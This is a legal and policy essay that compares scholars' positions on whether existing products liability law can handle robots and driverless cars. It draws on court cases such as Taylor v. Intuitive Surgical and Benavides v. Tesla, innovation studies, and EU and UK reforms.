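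When a program crashes and destroys someone's work, American courts usually refuse to award damages in tort because the loss is purely financial. This rule protected computer makers, but it does not protect robot makers when a robot physically injures someone. Calo told ABA Journal's *Robot Rules* that society tolerates software that destroys a thesis but "won't tolerate a robot running into somebody". He expected many early users to be old or disabled, so the first people to sue would attract sympathy, and the companies they sued would have money. Makers might respond by building only closed robots, or investors might put their money elsewhere.

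Calo therefore proposed that Congress protect makers of open robots from claims over a consumer's use of the robot, the outside software it ran, or the consumer's changes to its hardware. If a robot running third-party gardening software broke a neighbour's fence, the neighbour could not sue the robot's maker. The maker would remain liable for injuries caused by its own software on an unaltered robot, or by a carelessly designed platform. Calo rejected blanket immunity because it would remove an incentive to make robots safe. He also suggested that owners carry insurance, with more cover for a security robot than for a toy, and that Congress might later reconsider the immunity if robots flourished.

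Hubbard objects that immunity for sellers does little for innovation if the cost moves to owners, because buyers will count the extra insurance as part of the price. If owners are immune too, the victims of defective robots pay while everyone else enjoys the benefits. He adds that near-total immunity usually comes with safety regulation and some other compensation for victims. One of his examples is nuclear power, where the law that limits liability for reactor accidents also set up an insurance scheme.

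These objections are weaker against Calo than against a proposal for total immunity. Calo would keep makers liable for their own mistakes, and he proposes insurance because he recognises that uncompensated victims could damage the industry. His precedents also fit Hubbard's description poorly. American law protects gun makers from most claims over crimes committed with their guns, and websites from most claims over what users post. It provides no substitute fund, but victims can still sue the person who fired the gun or wrote the post. Under Calo's scheme, they could sue the robot's owner, whose insurance would make the claim worth more.

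Victims would still have trouble with proof. Calo wants a presumption against suing the maker unless the injury was clearly related to the platform's design, yet he thinks it can be very hard to tell which piece of software or hardware caused a problem. If nobody can tell, the maker wins. Existing law may already protect many of the makers he has in mind, because the supplier of a sound component is generally not liable for a bad product someone else builds from it. Calo's immunity may therefore help makers mainly by ending weak lawsuits early. He says gun makers suffered from legal costs and bad publicity even when the claims against them might have failed.

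### Cars that are safer overall

Marchant and Lindor argued in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (2012) that liability could deter companies from making cars that would save lives. They cited a US government study of 5,471 crashes that attributed 5,096 primarily to the driver and only 130 primarily to the vehicle. If driverless cars prevented nine in ten of these crashes and makers were liable for all the rest, makers would face about 550 claims instead of 130, even though the roads would be far safer.

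Marchant and Lindor expect makers to lose most of these cases because of hindsight. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company could make 500 small improvements to its software at $100,000 each, and that only one would prevent an accidental death, which a court values at $10 million. Before the accident, the company doesn't know which improvement matters, so it would have to spend $50 million to prevent $10 million of harm. At the trial, everyone knows which one it was, and the victim's expert can compare its $100,000 cost with the $10 million of harm. Marchant and Lindor accept that courts are supposed to judge the maker by what it knew when it built the car, but they think in practice an expert will almost always be able to say that the maker should have seen the improvement.

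Marchant and Lindor also doubt that juries will give makers much credit for overall safety. General Motors defended the position of the fuel tank in one of its pickups by arguing that the truck was safer overall than most vehicles, but a jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages. In cases about all-terrain vehicles, courts have generally stopped makers from offering evidence that other recreational vehicles are more dangerous. They add that people react especially angrily when a safety device hurts them.

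The remedies they discuss are liability limits set by legislation and preemption, in which federal law or regulation displaces state injury claims. Hubbard's main answer is that a good average safety record should not excuse an avoidable defect. If it did, the maker of a car that halved road deaths would have no legal reason to spend $5 to secure a loose cable that killed ten people a year.

Hubbard suggests that Marchant and Lindor would accept this result. That is a little unfair to them, because they acknowledge that protection "diminishes, if not eliminates" the incentive to make small safety improvements and say its value depends on how legislators balance the effects. But they don't say what the balance should be, so Hubbard's complaint about vagueness is justified.

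Both sides also rely on assumptions about car buyers. Hubbard thinks buyers will notice if immunity leaves them with higher insurance costs. Marchant and Lindor think buyers undervalue protection from future risks, so makers cannot fully recover their liability costs by charging more for a safer car. If they are right, immunity could increase sales more than Hubbard expects, because buyers would partly ignore the risk shifted to them. But buyers who ignore risk also put little pressure on makers to build safe cars, so liability becomes more important as an incentive.

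Hubbard finds preemption too uncertain to be an easy solution. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that a federal airbag standard displaced state injury claims, but in 2011 it held that a standard letting makers choose between two kinds of rear seat belt did not. Congress could write a clearer rule, but Hubbard expects strong opposition, partly because car companies can afford to lobby a regulator year after year and consumer groups mostly cannot.

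### Whether Hubbard meets his own standard

Hubbard's charge that his opponents assume a problem is partly right. In 2011 Calo had no court case about an open robot that had injured someone. Vladeck relies on a hypothetical accident, and Marchant and Lindor rely largely on striking verdicts. A company may not end up paying what a jury awards, and a few large awards do not show how often makers lose or whether they stop developing products as a result. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), Marchant and Rida Bazzi assessed the risk in more practical terms and concluded that manufacturers were right to worry.

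Hubbard's own evidence has similar gaps. He points to lifts, escalators and surgical robots, which all survived lawsuits. These examples show that liability does not always end a technology, but not whether companies abandoned other products for fear of being sued, whether injuries fell to an efficient level, or whether victims received what they were owed. Hubbard concludes that it is unsurprising that the law has balanced safety and innovation, because it was designed to do so, but the law's purpose does not show how well it works.

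Hubbard also makes the kind of claim he criticises in others. He says strict liability for all driverless accidents would severely hinder innovation, but offers no more evidence for this than Marchant and Lindor offer for the effects of ordinary liability. His best defence is that people who want to replace a working system should have to prove their case first. The Brookings policy paper *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* also found existing tort and contract law well equipped for driverless cars, with a few narrow exceptions.

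### Models that combine negligence with maker liability

Economists have tested some of these positions with mathematical models of how people respond to liability. Guerra and Pi (2015), in *Tort Law for Robots*, found that while only some people have adopted the technology, a negligence standard tailored to it gives the best incentives to take care. Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, modelled accidents between human and automated drivers and found that several familiar negligence-based rules could handle them. Both results support Hubbard's view that the law can adapt without fundamental change.

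Guerra and Pi later worked with Francesco Parisi on a rule called manufacturer residual liability, which goes further. Users and victims bear the losses their own negligence causes, and the maker pays for all other robot accidents. In their model, this rule comes close to giving people the right incentives to take care, limit how much they use robots and choose safer ones. It also gives makers a reason to invest in safety research.

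The delivery robots from the earlier example show how liability rules affect a company's incentive to do safety research. Under existing law, the company can leave out the $300 sensor and pay nothing for the $25 million of injuries the sensor would have prevented. Suppose its engineers find a way to make the sensor for $200. Leaving it out would now be a defect, so the company would have to spend $20 million fitting it. The discovery would make the company worse off unless buyers would pay more for a safer robot. Under residual liability, the company would already have been paying $25 million for the injuries, so the same discovery would save it $5 million.

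This is a serious problem for Hubbard, because he defends existing law partly as a way to encourage innovation. The cost-benefit test rewards companies for using safety measures that are already affordable, but it can discourage them from making new ones affordable. Residual liability also resolves his question about which accidents count, since the maker pays unless a user or victim was negligent. Juries can often judge negligence without the experts who make design cases expensive. The drawback is that makers of fully driverless cars would pay for most accidents and raise their prices, so some buyers might keep driving older, more dangerous cars.

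## Where the positions part and what the evidence shows

Much of the disagreement between Hubbard and his critics is about facts: whether liability slows innovation, whether victims can prove a defect in a machine that learns, and what happens to people whose injuries are too small to justify a lawsuit. Hubbard had little evidence on any of these questions in 2014, but there is somewhat more now.

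### Whether liability slows innovation

Hubbard's evidence is mainly a record of lawsuits over older machines. People who sued over lifts and escalators won some cases and lost others. Hubbard also lists suits over vending machines that served scalding soup or tipped over too easily. By the end of 2012, factories were using between 1.2 and 1.5 million industrial robots. Workers who sued the makers had generally lost, perhaps because it is easy to make a robot safe when a factory controls who goes near it. Drivers sued over cruise control, but carmakers continued to automate their cars.

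Hubbard's most detailed example is the da Vinci, Intuitive Surgical's surgical machine. By October 2013 the company faced about fifty products liability suits. It had defended several successfully and settled at least one. Critics also doubted that the machine was worth its price of more than $1.7 million. The president of the American obstetricians' association cited a study of 264,000 hysterectomy patients in which robotic surgery added about $2,000 per operation without demonstrable benefit. Hubbard did not take sides, but he thought the legal system was handling the dispute fairly because the company remained successful and patients and regulators could still challenge it.

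Intuitive Surgical has done very well since, despite lawsuits over its products. Its 2017 annual report lists about 43 individual product suits and another on behalf of 55 patients. It recorded $38.4 million in charges over three years to settle such claims, but spent nearly $2.3 billion buying back its shares in 2017 alone. It had 9,902 da Vinci systems in use at the end of 2024, 15% more than a year earlier (Intuitive, 2025).

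The da Vinci is still weak evidence about sophisticated robots. According to its maker's website, which Hubbard quotes in a footnote, the machine copies the surgeon's hand movements and cannot decide to move on its own. A list of machines that survived lawsuits also omits any that companies decided not to build.

In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) found a way to look for those missing inventions. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw-joint implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the plastic. DuPont faced one such suit a year in 1987 and 1988, but by 1994 it was facing 135. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants had similar trouble. Many suppliers responded by refusing to sell to makers of any implant, including heart valves.

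Galasso and Luo compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, using 46,645 patents in 2,696 technical categories. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures might themselves have put off buyers and inventors. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices, to about one patent per category per year instead of the 1.54 predicted from the comparison. The gap was about four times as large in 1995 as in 1990.

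Several checks suggest that the loss of supplies caused the fall in implant patenting. Foreign implant makers sold to the same worried patients and faced the same American liability law, but they could more easily buy materials outside the United States. Implant patenting by American firms fell relative to theirs. Companies moving their research from implants to other devices could explain at most 17% of the drop. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo offer the recovery only as an illustration, since other things could have caused it.

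This is awkward for Hubbard because the rules he defends already protect most suppliers of sound materials, yet these suppliers stopped serving implant makers. They left because implants brought in a tiny share of their revenue and the lawsuits were unpredictable. Plaintiffs sued DuPont because Vitek could not pay, as Hubbard would expect. Galasso and Luo think the same could happen in robotics, where many inventors are start-ups that might go bankrupt and harm is hard to predict. A firm that sells cameras to everyone may choose not to supply the few customers who build robots.

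The study doesn't justify shielding robot makers in general. Galasso and Luo cite Viscusi and Moore, who found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s also did more research. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability, probably because doctors who fear lawsuits want safer equipment. They later found in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that both the companies being sued and their competitors introduced fewer new products in the affected device category. But these companies' patenting did not slow, and litigation seemed to push them towards safer devices.

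Having fewer products can also be good if the missing ones were dangerous. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost implants cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract the injuries those implants would have caused. Their evidence best supports a narrow exemption for suppliers of general-purpose parts who have no say in the design. This exemption is closer to Calo's limited immunity than to the broader protection Marchant and Lindor discuss.

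Theory does not settle the matter either. *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?* (Langlais and Li, 2024) models a monopoly that sells a robot that sometimes acts by itself and sometimes leaves control to its user. In the model, strict liability and negligence both led the maker and the users to take the right amount of care, but under either rule the maker could spend too much or too little on research. No combination of the rules was consistently best. The model also assumes that a court can tell who should have been in control and whether they took enough care, which is much harder when a robot learns.

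### Proving a defect in a machine that learns

Karnow's chapter in *Robot Law* concerns foreseeability, the idea that people should answer only for harm they could have anticipated. If nobody could have predicted what an autonomous robot would do, it is hard to call its maker or user negligent. Karnow suggests that strict liability may not apply to them either. He defines autonomy narrowly enough to exclude the drones of the time, so his argument concerns future machines. He ends by speculating that robots' actions may eventually fit traditional tort law and change how courts apply its tests. Rachum-Twaig (2020) is similarly pessimistic, describing the actions of AI-based robots as "almost inherently unforeseeable".

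The more precisely a maker must foresee a harm to be liable for it, the harder it is for an injured person to win. Suppose a delivery robot learns to save time by cutting between parked cars, and it hits a child. No engineer predicted that route, but one could easily have predicted that a robot trained to save time would find risky shortcuts. The maker wins if the court requires it to have foreseen the route, but foreseeability is barely an obstacle to the child's claim if foreseeing risky shortcuts is enough.

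*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the Journal of Tort Law, argues for asking the broader question. It traces unpredictability to developers' choices, such as putting accuracy ahead of interpretability, and concludes that developers should not escape liability just because the exact path to an injury was obscure. Under this approach, courts would use broad categories favourable to victims to decide whether a developer owed a duty of care. They would still examine the details to decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the harm was too remote.

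Hubbard reaches a similar result without changing the law, by letting the victim's expert challenge the decision to let the robot learn. This addresses much of Karnow's concern but leaves the child's family with a difficult case. They have to show that a robot with tighter limits on its learning would have avoided the child, and at a reasonable cost. They need the robot's data and an expert the judge will accept. Hubbard cites a Louisiana case in which a mechanical engineer could testify about a crate-stacking robot without being a robotics specialist. South Carolina's highest court, however, overturned a verdict against Ford partly because an electrical engineer's evidence about cruise control was unreliable. Hubbard expects courts to demand more specialised experts as robots become more sophisticated.

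Court cases since 2014 have tested this only indirectly. One of them overturned a da Vinci verdict that Hubbard had cited. In 2008, a surgeon who had performed only two supervised operations with the machine removed Fred Taylor's prostate. Intuitive advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no previous lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's was 39, and he had had three such operations. The surgery tore his rectal wall, and he died about four years later. In 2013, a jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning or instructing the surgeon.

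The Washington Supreme Court threw out that verdict in February 2017, by six votes to three according to the Associated Press (2017). Owens explained in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2017) that the company also had a duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the machine and decided which surgeons could use it. The majority added that a jury should judge the warnings by strict liability, not negligence. Intuitive settled the case confidentially that November, so no second jury heard it.

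The ruling has little to do with learning machines, since a surgeon controlled the da Vinci and the dispute was about warnings. But it weakens Hubbard's claim that differences between states matter little. Washington based its law on section 402A, the 1964 rule that Hubbard thought American courts had largely abandoned. The court also applied strict liability to warnings, where he would expect a weighing of costs and benefits.

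*Benavides v. Tesla* involved a machine closer to the robots Hubbard had in mind. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had bent down to look for his phone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the blame and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal.

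The victims' lawyers criticised decisions that people at Tesla had made, such as letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and doing too little to keep their attention on the road. The jury therefore did not have to work out why Autopilot, which relies on machine learning, failed to stop the car. This is how Hubbard expects such cases to work, and it suggests that existing law can cope when a machine's mistake is traceable to a person's decision. The victims had more trouble getting the evidence. Tesla had said it did not have some of the crash data, and an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. The data recording that Hubbard recommends helps victims only if they can get the data.

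The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive changes the rules on proof. A court can order a maker to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the maker refuses. It will also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can then try to prove otherwise. According to the preamble, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

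Hubbard, writing about the United States, predicted that victims would mostly fail to get easier rules of proof. The EU directive shows that a legislature can ease the burden while still requiring a defect. More victims with good claims should win, which would restore some of the incentive to build safe robots that makers lose when proof is too hard. Some makers will also pay damages for robots that had no defect because they cannot explain what the machine did, though nobody yet knows how often this will happen. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date.

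The European Commission proposed a second directive, on fault-based claims, in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025. Langlais and Li described the two proposals as a response to gaps that could leave victims of robot accidents with nobody liable in practice.

### Injuries too small to sue over

Easier proof is not much use to people who cannot find a lawyer, and Hubbard concedes that lawyers will turn down many small claims against makers. Exchanging evidence before a products trial can easily take more than a year, and the lawyer usually has to pay the experts in the meantime. If the possible award is huge, a lawyer may still accept a case that will probably fail.

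Invented figures can illustrate how large the gap could be. Suppose a products case costs a lawyer $150,000 to prepare and has a 50% chance of success, and the lawyer keeps a third of any award. The case is worth taking only if the damages exceed $900,000. A claim against a careless driver might cost $5,000 and have an 80% chance of success, so it would be worth taking if the damages exceeded $18,750. Someone with $100,000 in medical bills and lost wages could find a lawyer to sue the driver but not the maker of a driverless car.

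Hubbard treats this mostly as a question of who bears the loss, but it also affects safety. A defect that causes $20,000 of harm to each of 10,000 people does $200 million of damage, yet under these figures none of them could sue alone. A defect that causes $5 million of harm to each of 20 people does half as much damage, but many lawyers would take those cases. The maker therefore has more reason to fix the less harmful defect.

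Lawyers can partly solve this by grouping claims. Intuitive Surgical complained that lawyers were advertising nationally for dissatisfied da Vinci patients. Many of the resulting claims involved certain scissor instruments, some with a tip cover that the company had withdrawn in 2012, and the company settled many claims through mediation. Grouping works when many people can blame the same part, but it is much less useful to someone whom a robot injures in a new way.

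Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the people injured, who do not have to prove a defect. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, including the maker. A victim who was partly to blame may still receive less, and the insurer may refuse to cover an owner who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

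This rule answers several of Hubbard's objections to other schemes. It defines which accidents are covered and leaves products liability in place between the insurer and the maker. An insurer that has paid 500 modest claims over the same braking fault can afford an expert that no single victim could. If the insurer cannot prove a defect, the victim is still paid and car owners share the loss through their premiums, although the maker is not held liable. The rule applies only to vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves, so it would not help a patient injured by a hospital robot.

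### Harm too large for any company to pay for

White and Baum (2017), in *Liability Law for Present and Future Robotics Technology*, agree with Hubbard that existing law, or minor variations of it, can readily handle present and near-future robots. They expect more difficulty if people build robots that deserve to be legal persons or that could cause a global catastrophe.

The incentives Hubbard describes depend on makers being able to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a company worth $1 billion sells a robot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can lose only what it has, so the risk costs it about $1 million. It would save money by not spending $2 million to remove the danger. A bad enough catastrophe might also leave no court to hear the claim.

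American law already has special rules for nuclear power. The statute Hubbard cites originally capped liability for a reactor accident at $560 million, with the expectation that Congress would probably provide further relief if losses exceeded that amount. Regulators must also approve a reactor before it runs, because a lawsuit after an accident would come too late.
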